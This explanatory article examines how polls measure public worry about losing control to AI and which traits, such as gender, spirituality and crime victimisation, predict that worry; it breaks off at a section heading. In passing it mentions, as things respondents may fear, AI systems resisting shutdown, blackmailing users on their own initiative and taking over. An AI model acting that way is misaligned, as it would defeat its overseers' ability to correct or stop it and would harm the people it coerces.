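# Which personal experiences and traits predict concern about loss of control to AI

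## What does worry about losing control to AI mean in a survey, and how common is it?

Loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act, or make major decisions, in ways people can no longer direct or stop. AI takeover is its extreme form. Pollsters in the United States and Britain regularly ask the public about such dangers, and academic researchers use similar questions to find out who worries most. The researchers compare women with men, religious people with secular ones, crime victims with non-victims, and people who know the technology with those who do not.

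Survey answers depend heavily on the question. One person may dislike AI because a scammer could clone her daughter's voice, while another may fear a system that resists every attempt to shut it down. Many pollsters count both as "concerned about AI", although a trait that predicts worry about scams may not predict worry about shutdown.

### Loss of control, misuse and general concern

General AI concern is a person's overall level of worry about AI. Academic researchers usually measure it as an average over many specific worries, while pollsters tend to ask one broad question. Pew Research Center (2026), for example, asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Of the 3,488 US adults who answered between 22 and 28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier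 the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%. The question does not mention control, so someone thinking about homework and someone thinking about human extinction can give the same answer.

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for example in scams, surveillance or attacks. Worry about it is widespread and often focuses on specific harms. When the Office for National Statistics (2026), Britain's statistical agency, asked adults in June 2026 how AI could make their lives worse, 81% mentioned finding it hard to tell whether news or information is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% a greater chance of cybercrime.

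In September 2025, the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 American adults a question about misuse. It asked whether in the next few years AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave the development of weapons of mass destruction and "blackmailing users" as examples. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% answered yes, 17% answered no, and 20% were unsure. The blackmail example makes the result harder to interpret, because a respondent may picture a criminal using an AI tool, which is misuse, or an AI system blackmailing people on its own initiative, which is closer to loss of control.

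To measure worry about loss of control itself, a survey question has to exclude harm that people cause using AI. In September 2026, CBS News asked whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do. Without the words "on their own", respondents could be thinking of a terrorist or a government using AI.

Some survey questions touch on loss of control to AI without measuring worry about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, but its headline finding concerns a preference. A person can oppose putting AI in charge and still feel sure that it will never happen. On 25 September 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked Britons how much confidence they had in AI companies' ability both to control their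 models and to stop others from using them for hacking. Survey researchers call such a question double-barrelled, because someone who trusts the companies on control but not on hacking cannot answer it accurately.

Pollsters most often use human extinction as a proxy for loss of control because everyone understands it, but the two ideas only partly overlap. A figure for "worry that AI will end humanity" includes some worry about misuse, since people could cause extinction by using AI to design a pathogen, for example, without any AI system escaping control. It also leaves out the worry that people will permanently lose control of AI but survive.

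### How the wording changes the answer

Two American polls from the spring of 2026 show how much the answer format alone may shift a result. In March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI, on a scale from "very" downwards. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to tick all that applied. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious" and 38% "skeptical".

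Chance cannot explain a gap of 33 points. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most about 0.98/√*n*, which gives 2.6 points for Quinnipiac's sample and 3.0 for YouGov's. (Weighting, which corrects a sample that does not match the population, widens these margins somewhat.) The question format is a better explanation. On a scale, a mildly uneasy person will probably choose "somewhat concerned", because the options below it amount to a denial. On a list, the same person can tick "cautious" instead. Part of the gap may also come from how the pollsters reach people. Quinnipiac's live interviewers dial random telephone numbers, whereas YouGov's panellists answer alone on a screen.

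The word "concerned" is also ambiguous in questions about extinction, because it combines how probable people think the event is with how much it would matter. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred may reasonably be very concerned, given that everyone would die. Asking whether extinction is "likely" removes most of that ambiguity and produces a much smaller number. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Just 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Researchers call an issue's importance to people relative to other issues its salience, which can stay low even when worry is high.

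In YouGov's daily question of 10 September 2026, Britons had to choose whether AI ending all human life is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The question did not specify a date or a degree of likelihood. "Realistic" is a lower bar than "likely", so someone who does not dismiss the idea could choose it without being afraid or expecting it to happen.

A condition in a survey question can affect what an answer means even more than an adjective can. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans think it very likely that such AI will cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it "without proper safeguards". This is evidence of concern, as the institute presents it, but the concern is hypothetical, because a respondent who fully expects proper safeguards can agree without worrying at all. "Significant harm" also includes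 many outcomes short of disaster.

Survey questions that ask people to choose between dangers show which danger seems larger, but not how large either seems. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults to suppose that a human extinction event occurred, and to say whether technology or an environmental cause was more likely to be responsible. 27% chose technology, 51% chose an environmental cause, and 22% did not know. The question gave both AI and nuclear weapons as examples of technology, so the 27% is not a figure for AI alone.

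Far fewer Britons name AI as a threat unprompted than say it concerns them when asked directly. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked about 1,500 adults in Great Britain to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction over the next century, without giving them a list. Around 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults specifically about AI in December 2025, 75% said they were concerned that it could eventually threaten humanity. The sixteen months between the surveys may account for some of the difference, but most of it is probably because YouGov's question mentioned AI.

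This suggests that many people form an opinion on the spot. A Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults in October 2025 also suggests this. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) took its headline from one of the poll's questions, but 61% of respondents also thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two beliefs are an odd combination, though they do not strictly contradict each other, since AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people. Researchers studying which traits go with such answers should expect a good deal of noise in them.

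### How common the worry was in autumn 2026

The autumn polls began almost immediately after an unusual burst of AI news, so they measure opinion at a time of alarm. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call.

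The London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents rated the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% chose "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining respondents, about 15%, were in none of these groups.

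In Public First's poll, 63% of respondents rated the risk "moderate" or higher, and 37% rated it "significant" or higher. The 63% figure was reported more widely, but as a measure of fear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used "fear" in its headline, and Landymore's article used "terrified". Public First had asked people to estimate the risk, and someone can judge a risk moderate without being terrified of it, as many do with car accidents.

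Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll had 1,202 respondents, according to *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

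The phrase "could potentially" makes agreement easy, so the 38% who chose the strongest answer are probably a better measure of settled worry than the 73%. That 38% is close to the 37% in the Politico poll who rated the risk significant or almost certain. The match may be a coincidence, since one question asked about a feeling and the other about a probability, and nobody knows whether the same sort of people gave both answers. Still, two pollsters using different methods that month each found that a little over a third of American adults chose the more serious answers.

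Neither question isolates loss of control. Quinnipiac came closer with a second question, which asked whether respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself.) 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm.

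The 33% is not the share of Americans who fear losing control of AI. It is too low because it leaves out people who are badly frightened of both dangers but slightly more frightened of malicious people, who are counted in the 52%. But it is also too high, because some respondents chose a danger without being much worried about it. A quarter of the sample had said they were not concerned about human survival, yet only 14% in all avoided choosing between the two dangers, so at least 11% of respondents chose one after saying they were not concerned. Few people answered "no harm" because they had to volunteer that answer.

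Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The poll shows that more Americans rank misuse first, by 19 points, but a forced choice doesn't measure how much more each of them worries about it. In studies of predictors, a trait associated with concern about human survival may therefore reflect fear of other people as much as fear of machines.

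British figures suggest that concern was already high before the September warnings. The 75% in YouGov's December 2025 survey was made up of 29% who were very concerned and 45% who were somewhat concerned (the parts do not add up because of rounding), while 20% were not very or not at all concerned. These results are close to the American ones from nine months later, though a smaller share of Britons were very concerned. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026), a survey from April 2026, found more negative than positive feeling about AI in general in Britain, though many people were undecided. In the week of the September warnings, pollsters were reporting a rise in worry, as in YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, although "impact" covers jobs and schools as well as control.

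Worry about the pace of AI is also common, but it is separate from worry about losing control, since people can want AI to slow down for the sake of their jobs. In October 2026, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

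### Predictors, adjusted associations and survey experiments

National totals hide differences between groups, some of them recent. For example, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in the United States, concern that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. A predictor is a trait or experience that is statistically associated with more or less worry, whether or not it causes the difference. If older people worry more, age is a predictor, even if the reason is the news they watch or the decade in which they grew up.

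Among the predictors, victimisation means having personally suffered a crime or abuse, online or offline. Religiosity is attachment to a religion's beliefs and practice, and spirituality is a personal sense of the spiritual. Surveys often measure the two separately because people can have one without the other. Self-rated knowledge is how much people say they know about AI, which may differ a lot from what a test or their occupation shows.

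The main risk in comparing groups is confounding, in which a third trait produces a link between two others. Suppose the women in a town are more often religious than the men and also worry more about AI, but religion has no influence on worry. Religious adults would still worry more on average, because a larger share of them are women than among other adults.

| Group (invented) | People | Worried | Share worried |
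|---|---|---|---|
| Religious women | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Non-religious women | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Religious men | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Non-religious men | 400 | 160 | 40% |

In the town, 320 of the 500 religious people worry (64%), compared with 230 of the 500 non-religious people (46%). The 18-point gap exists entirely because most religious people there are women. Within each gender, religious and non-religious people are equally likely to worry. A pollster who ignored gender could mistake the gap for an effect of religion.

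An adjusted association is the link between one predictor and worry after the researcher has held other measured traits constant, usually by means of a regression. A regression fits an equation to everyone's answers at once. For the town, with each trait coded 1 if a person has it and 0 if not, the equation is:

worry = 0.40 + 0.30 × woman + 0.00 × religious

The adjusted association is zero for religion and 30 points for being a woman. Opinion polls in the press almost never make this adjustment. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. That ten-point gap is unadjusted, so some of it could come from differences in age or gender between the two groups.

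Researchers also report the variance explained, or R², which is the share (from 0 to 1) of the differences between people's answers that a set of predictors accounts for. R² is often lower than readers expect. In the town, a 30-point gap between women and men gives an R² of only 0.09, because many women do not worry and many men do. A predictor can be real and matter for a whole population, yet be nearly useless for guessing what one person thinks.

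A researcher can hold constant only what the survey measured, so an unmeasured trait, such as a generally anxious temperament, may still explain a link that remains in the regression. Researchers can also adjust for too much. If religious belief made people distrust technology companies, and that distrust made them worry, then holding distrust constant would remove part of the effect of belief.

A survey experiment avoids these problems by randomly splitting respondents into groups and showing each group a different text or question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every trait, measured or not, so the researcher can attribute a difference in their answers to what they saw. A researcher could easily test the effect of wording by asking a random half of one sample how concerned they are about extinction from AI, and the other half how likely they think it is. Comparisons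 between separate polls, such as Quinnipiac's and YouGov's in the spring, are weaker evidence because the pollster, method and sample differ as well as the wording.

Researchers can randomly assign people to read a news article or watch a video, but they cannot randomly assign most of the traits in question, such as religion, age or a history of abuse. To study those, they rely on associations adjusted for other factors and on surveys that follow the same people over time.

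## How well do personal traits predict who worries?

Gender, age, education, income, politics and religion, even together, are weak predictors of how worried someone is about AI. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on psychology and reasoning, tested twelve such traits in a sample of Americans and found that together they explained 8% of the variation in general AI concern. Researchers have less often tested whether traits predict fear of losing control to AI, but the few results suggest that they predict it no better.

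### Sixteen concerns and twelve traits

Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey of 403 people in the United States, whom Clearer Thinking recruited in October 2025 through Positly, its online recruitment platform. Participants first said how much they knew about AI and how concerned they were about its effects on their own lives and on society. They then rated sixteen possible harms, one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The harms included job losses, scams, autonomous weapons and the suffering of AI systems.

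People worried more for society than for themselves. About society, 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern, while 35% did so about their own lives, and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves than about society. Each participant's score was averaged over the sixteen harms. The median was 2.63, and three quarters of participants scored above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, those two figures imply a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.93 points.

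Averaging the sixteen items makes sense only if people who worry about one thing also tend to worry about the others, and they did. The mean correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers, found one dominant factor that accounted for about half the variance. This is nearly the same finding, because if all sixteen items correlated at exactly 0.48, a single factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51%, of the variance. Some of that common factor may reflect habit, though, since some people tend to choose the top of a scale whatever the question.

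Clearer Thinking also ran an experiment on wording. It showed 200 randomly chosen participants a one-sentence definition of each harm, and showed the other 203 a longer description with examples as well. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a standard deviation of 0.93, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.18 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of 0.32. Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference is therefore too strong.

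Both groups read about all sixteen harms, so comparing them cannot show whether the list itself made people more worried. The general questions were asked again at the end to test this, but Travis M. does not report whether participants' answers changed.

Clearer Thinking ran a regression of average concern on twelve traits: age, gender, education, self-rated knowledge of AI, three measures of conservatism (overall, fiscal and social), social class, household income, how urban the person's area was, religiosity and spirituality. Once the other traits were held constant, just two had a link with concern that was statistically significant and large enough to matter. More spiritual people were more concerned, with a β of 0.12 (p = 0.003), and women were more concerned than men, with a β of 0.25 (p = 0.008). Here β is the adjusted association, and p is the probability of a result at least that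 large if there were no link.

### What an R² of 0.08 means for one person

The twelve traits in the regression together explained 8% of the variation in concern (R² = 0.08). Guessing the sample average for everyone would typically miss by 0.93 points on the 0–4 scale. Using all twelve traits would reduce the typical miss to about 0.89 points, or 96% of its original size (√(1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.96).

The R² of 0.08 slightly overstates how well the traits predict concern. A regression always fits some accidental patterns, and twelve columns of random numbers would produce an R² of about 0.03 in a sample this size. The usual correction lowers 0.08 to roughly 0.05. The measure of concern is reliable enough that noise doesn't explain the low figure. The standard formula for the reliability of an average over sixteen items gives 0.94 out of 1, so most of the variation in scores reflects consistent differences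 in how people answered.

Travis M. does not say whether the two β coefficients are standardised (expressed in standard deviations) or in raw points, but the p-values suggest raw points. In a sample of about 400, a standardised coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so a standardised β of 0.25 would be five standard errors from zero, with a p-value near one in a million. The reported p-value of 0.008 corresponds to fewer than three standard errors. Women therefore probably scored about a quarter of a point higher than men with the same other traits. Since the standard deviation is close to one point, the gap is also about a quarter of a standard deviation.

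If worry follows a bell curve among both women and men, and women's average is 0.25 standard deviations higher, a randomly chosen woman is more worried than a randomly chosen man 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal. This probability is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the difference between the averages in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

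Small gaps between groups matter more at the extremes. On the same bell curves, about 15% of women would exceed the level of worry that 10% of men exceed. If there were equal numbers of men and women, women would make up about three fifths of the people above that level. A campaigner looking for very worried people could therefore find gender somewhat useful.

Spirituality and gender are about equally strong predictors of concern, even though spirituality has the smaller coefficient. The 0.25 for gender is the whole gap between women and men, while the 0.12 for spirituality is probably the difference for each step up the scale, so a very spiritual person and a completely unspiritual one would differ by several times that. Based on the p-values, each trait accounts for about 2% of the variance that the other eleven leave unexplained.

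Some traits may also appear not to predict concern because they overlap with other traits. If two traits correlate at 0.8, as overall and social conservatism plausibly do, their effects are hard to separate in a regression, and the standard error on each grows by about two thirds. Both can then look unimportant even if one of them matters. This probably changes little for politics, because conservatism was related to only two of the sixteen concerns even without adjusting for other traits. The evidence that knowledge doesn't predict concern is weaker at the extremes, since only ten participants called themselves experts and only one claimed no knowledge.

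### Ceding control and superintelligence

Two of the sixteen items come close to loss of control. One, which ranked seventh for average concern, was about ceding more and more control to AIs. Clearer Thinking defined this as automated systems taking over functions of society until humans have less say in decisions and in the future. The other, which ranked thirteenth, was about superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all forms of misuse.

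Travis M. lists a correlation between a trait and a single concern only if it was statistically significant and larger than 0.15 in either direction. No trait's correlation with worry about ceding control met that threshold. For worry about superintelligence, only spirituality's did (r = 0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30). Spirituality on its own therefore accounts for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences in worry about superintelligence.

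Neither item measures only concern about loss of control. The longer description of ceding control used algorithms that choose advertisements and fill social media feeds as its examples, so some participants may have been rating their irritation with those algorithms. The text on superintelligence included the possibility of one person using such a system to control the world, which is misuse, before the question of whether anyone could control the system.

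The cut-off at 0.15 also makes similar results look different. Being a woman was listed for concern about autonomous weapons, with a correlation of 0.17, but not for concern about superintelligence. With about 400 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.10, so a listed 0.17 and an unlisted 0.14 would be statistically indistinguishable. The missing entry is therefore poor evidence that women and men are equally concerned about superintelligence.

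As a group, the listed correlations are unlikely to be flukes. Sixteen concerns and twelve traits make 192 pairs, and we would expect fewer than one to pass the cut-off by chance. Travis M. lists twelve correlations. Five pair spirituality or religiosity with concern about AI relationships, AI suffering or superintelligence, and a sixth pairs spirituality with concern about autonomous weapons. Four link forms of conservatism with less concern about inequality and bias. In the other two, women are more concerned about autonomous weapons and inequality.

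### Sorting people into types

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for distinct types of people rather than averaging concern on a single scale from low to high. They used answers from 5,255 US adults to an August 2024 Pew survey. Pew recruits its panel from a random sample of addresses, so the panel represents the population much better than an online volunteer sample.

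The analysis used nine questions. Six measured concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. The other three covered whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it to make important decisions, and whether they thought regulation goes far enough. None was about losing control to AI, although the question on trust comes close.

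Latent class analysis assumes that everyone belongs to one of a few hidden classes, each with its own probability of giving each answer. Within a class, a person's answer to one question should reveal nothing further about the answer to another. The probability of a complete set of nine answers is then:

P(answers) = sum over classes of [class share × P(answer 1 in that class) × … × P(answer 9 in that class)]

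A computer searches for the class shares and answer probabilities that best fit the survey. Rafe and colleagues settled on four classes.

| Class | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six worries | Who is more likely to be in it, compared with Concerned Pragmatists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Widely spread, with about half "not at all" or "not too" concerned | Men, Hispanic adults, people under 50 |
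| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" | Political independents and, slightly, men |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" | (comparison group) |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" | Black adults and, slightly, Republicans; people over 65 are less likely |

Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans fall into four qualitatively different classes rather than along a single scale from low to high concern, but their results fit a single scale almost as well. The classes differ mainly in which answer option their members tick, and dividing a single scale into four would produce much the same pattern. Choosing four classes was also partly a judgement. Statistical fit kept improving up to seven classes, the most they tried, and they rejected five because the smallest class would have held only 1.5% of the sample. The method also requires answers to be unrelated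 within each class, but 26 of the 36 pairs of questions violated this.

Gender was the strongest and clearest predictor among the traits. Men had 1.96 times women's odds of being in the least worried class, AI Ambivalent, rather than Concerned Pragmatists. For example, if there were 17 Ambivalent women for every 100 Pragmatist women, there would be about 33 Ambivalent men for every 100 Pragmatist men. Gender made no clear difference to whether people were in the most worried class, Extreme Alarm, so men and women differed mostly at the unworried end. People over 65 were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in either the least or the most worried class, which a comparison of averages would tend to hide.

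Party and ideology overlap as predictors, so quoting the figure for only one of them gives a misleading picture of who is alarmed. Republicans had 1.20 times Democrats' odds of Extreme Alarm, but each step towards conservatism on a five-step scale multiplied the odds by 0.90. For a Republican two steps more conservative than a Democrat, the two figures nearly cancel out (1.20 × 0.90² = 0.97).

All the traits together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.025, which measures how much they improve the probability that the model assigns to each person's actual class. A model that uses only the class shares assigns a probability of about 28% (the geometric mean across respondents), and adding the traits raises it to about 29%. The pseudo-R² is not a share of variance, so it shouldn't be compared directly with Clearer Thinking's 0.08.

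The classes also differed in their opinions about driving. On a scale from 1 (a major problem) to 3 (not a problem), the Extreme Alarm class rated drivers' phone use at 1.19 on average and the AI Ambivalent class rated it at 1.45. The Extreme Alarm class also rated speeding, drunk driving and the other road hazards as more serious than the other classes did. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to worldviews, with people who find one hazard threatening also finding others threatening. A habit of choosing the strongest option could also produce some of this pattern. Under either explanation, part of the worry about AI that surveys measure isn't specific to AI.

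### Large gaps between groups, little prediction of individuals

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of older surveys by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports mixed evidence on whether gender, age and education are consistently associated with attitudes to AI. Personality, political leaning and trust can be associated with those attitudes, but knowledge of AI was not a reliable predictor across them. A trait's association with attitudes may also differ between countries and between uses of AI. The reviewers knew of no meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of how demographics relate to general opinion of AI. Their own review was not systematic and dealt mainly with North America and Europe.

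Dreksler and colleagues nevertheless write that individual and geographic differences "can be stark". Stark differences can occur alongside a low R², as in the invented town with its 30-point gap. They cite a November 2021 Pew survey in which 79% of adults aged 50 to 64 and 63% of those aged 18 to 24 were concerned about AI making important life decisions for people, a topic close to loss of control. In a sample split equally between the two age groups, that 16-point gap gives an R² of only 0.03.

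Countries differ far more. In a 2022 Ipsos survey that Dreksler and colleagues also cite, 78% of respondents in China and 35% in the United States agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. In a sample drawn half from each country, nationality alone would account for about 19% of the variance in answers. Studies within one country exclude this variation, so their low R² values apply to differences among people in the same country.

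The use of single questions is another reason for caution. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, 65% of surveys used single questions and 35% combined several into an index. A passing mood or a misreading affects one answer much more than it affects the average of sixteen answers. This noise usually weakens correlations, so a trait may be linked to fear of superintelligence somewhat more strongly than a single question shows.

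### What a general average can hide about fear of takeover

A low R² for general AI concern does not rule out traits that predict fear of takeover well. Suppose a trait made people half a point more worried about each of ceding control and superintelligence, twice the gap between women and men, but did not affect Clearer Thinking's other fourteen concerns. The average over all sixteen items would rise by only 2 × 0.5/16, or 0.06 points. This is less than the standard error on the gender gap, so the regression would almost certainly miss it.

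The most direct test is *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), which analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, conducted for the government in June 2023. According to its model, about 40% strongly agreed with the statement "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" and another 30% somewhat agreed.

Researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a map of which answers depend directly on which others, and used it to calculate how much of the variation in fear of uncontrollable AI each variable explains by itself. Personal traits explained very little: 2.3% for age, 0.6% for education, 0.2% for sex, and nothing for voting intention. The belief that AI will make everyday life easier explained 41%. Of those who strongly rejected that belief, 64% strongly feared uncontrollable AI, compared with 23% of those who strongly held it.

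The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages, which look too high. For example, Cremaschi and colleagues give 28.6% for people's opinion of the European Union's AI rules, but the probabilities they publish with it imply about 8% if the four levels of agreement are scored 1 to 4. The figures for traits, however, would be slightly too low if the fitting procedure dropped a weak direct link between a demographic trait and the fear. The network has no such links, so age and sex can affect the fear only through interest in AI or beliefs about it.

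A belief can predict the fear strongly without causing it. Someone who dislikes AI may call it both useless and uncontrollable, and both answers would then express that dislike. Beliefs about AI almost always predict other beliefs about AI better than gender or education does.

Another measure of extreme outcomes gave a similar result for most traits. In *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025), 664 students estimated the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI, or "P(doom)". Their estimates varied with socioeconomic status, but not significantly with gender, department or type of degree. These estimates can include catastrophes caused by misuse as well as loss of control. Engineering students are also more alike than the general public, which makes differences harder to find.

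Standard demographics also leave out traits that may matter more. In a June 2023 survey of 402 Americans, people who were more neurotic or lonelier tended to have less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). *Conditional Values* (2026), a cross-country study of general attitudes to AI, identifies belief in the benefits of science and technology as the most consistent predictor. But removing that belief from the model reduced its chance of ranking a person favourable to AI above an unfavourable one by only about two percentage points. Neither Clearer Thinking nor Rafe and colleagues included having been the victim of a crime among the traits they tested.

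## Are people who have been victims of crime or online abuse more worried about AI?

Victims of crime or online abuse are probably more worried about misuse of AI, but the difference looks small. No published study appears to have tested whether they are also more afraid of losing control of AI. The closest evidence comes from research on fear of cybercrime, patients' trust in hospitals that use AI, and what people who have suffered discrimination expect of AI.

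When researchers ask how experience affects opinions of AI, they usually mean experience using AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults about eight possible harms of AI and defined "prior experience" as having used a tool such as ChatGPT. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, measured nine aspects of AI anxiety among 1,151 adults, including fear of a machine revolt, which is close to fear of AI takeover. They focused on gender, generation and exposure to technology.

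### Why a past crime might matter, and why it might not

People tend to judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind. Someone who remembers losing money to a caller with a cloned voice may therefore think such scams are more likely than other people do. But that memory should mostly raise fear of similar events. It gives the victim no obvious reason to fear an AI system that resists shutdown.

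A crime can also change how well people think they could protect themselves or recover. *Connected and fearful?* (Brands and van Wilsem, 2019) explains that people with a lower social position may feel more vulnerable because they have fewer resources to prevent a crime or cope with its consequences. Poverty could therefore produce a link between victimisation and worry if it makes people both easier targets and more anxious.

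Lost trust is the explanation that applies most broadly. A victim who got no help from the police, the bank or the website may stop believing that anyone prevents such harm. This distrust could plausibly extend to AI, because fear of losing control of AI is partly doubt that companies and governments can keep it in check.

On the other hand, victims can get used to crime. Someone whose bank refunds a fraud within a week may expect to cope with the next one too. Non-victims also worry about what they hear from others, which Brands and van Wilsem call "imagined victimization", and this narrows the gap in worry between the two groups.

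Internet use also complicates the comparison. *How does heavy Internet usage affect cybercrime victimization* uses the spread of fast mobile internet in Europe to separate the effects of heavy use from the traits of people who choose it. Heavy use made people more likely to suffer cybercrime and to consider themselves well informed about its risks.

If that confidence reduces worry, a simple comparison will understate the effect of being a victim. Suppose half of a population uses the internet heavily, and 40% of heavy users and 20% of light users have been victims. Among non-victims, 40% of heavy users and 55% of light users worry, and being a victim adds 10 points in each group. Then 55% of all victims worry, compared with 49% of all non-victims. A researcher who ignored internet use would find a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

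### Past victims and fear of crime

Criminologists have argued for decades about whether victims are more afraid of crime. *Impact of Victimization on Fear* (1987) describes the earlier research as surprisingly inconclusive, so much so that some people's fears had come to be seen as irrational. Its own analysis found that victimisation clearly and consistently affected both attitudes and behaviour.

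Research on online crime has been similarly mixed. Brands and van Wilsem describe one study in which harassment, hacking, fraud and cyberattacks all predicted fear of cybercrime, and two others that found no significant link. One of the two used a non-random sample of American students, so it is weak evidence against a modest effect. In their own large, representative Dutch survey, victimisation predicted fear of online financial crime.

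*Fear of economic cybercrime across Europe* (Cook, Giommoni and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest idea of the size of the link. It uses face-to-face interviews from 2018 with 20,098 internet users in the 28 countries then in the European Union. Respondents rated from 1 to 4 how concerned they were about becoming victims of crimes such as online identity theft, account hacking and ransomware.

Victims scored 0.131 points higher than other people, and people who knew a victim scored 0.063 points higher. Cook and colleagues adjusted these differences for country, sex, age, education, employment, trouble paying bills, rural residence, internet use and security habits. The gap between women and men was also 0.131 points.

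The figure for victims, 0.131, is probably the whole gap in fear between victims and non-victims. Cook and colleagues describe the measure as a count of the types of crime each person had suffered, which would make 0.131 the difference for each additional type. However, its standard error is about what a yes-or-no measure would produce in a sample this size. A gap of 0.131 is roughly a sixth of a standard deviation and accounts for less than 1% of the variation in fear, whatever share of people are victims.

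The true gap could be somewhat larger. Victims may take more precautions because the crime frightened them, in which case holding precautions constant hides part of the crime's effect. Cook and colleagues also had to leave out 5,662 people who did not use the internet, some of whom may have stopped after a bad experience. But the link may not be entirely causal, since an anxious person may notice and remember more attempted frauds than a relaxed one.

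The same data only partly support the idea that heavy internet users are less afraid. People who shopped online were 0.105 points less afraid than people who did not, but people who used the internet more often were more afraid.

Direct experience cannot account for most fear of crime, because far more people are afraid than have recently been victims. Cook and colleagues cite official figures for England and Wales that imply about one person in twelve is a victim of fraud or cybercrime each year. In Scotland, half of adults worried about someone using their card or bank details. If Scotland had the same rate, the past year's victims would make up at most a sixth of those who worried. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, at least a third of Americans have said they are afraid to walk alone at night throughout nearly sixty years of polling, even though crime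 rose and fell a great deal in that time.

### The Australian survey of AI-enabled crime

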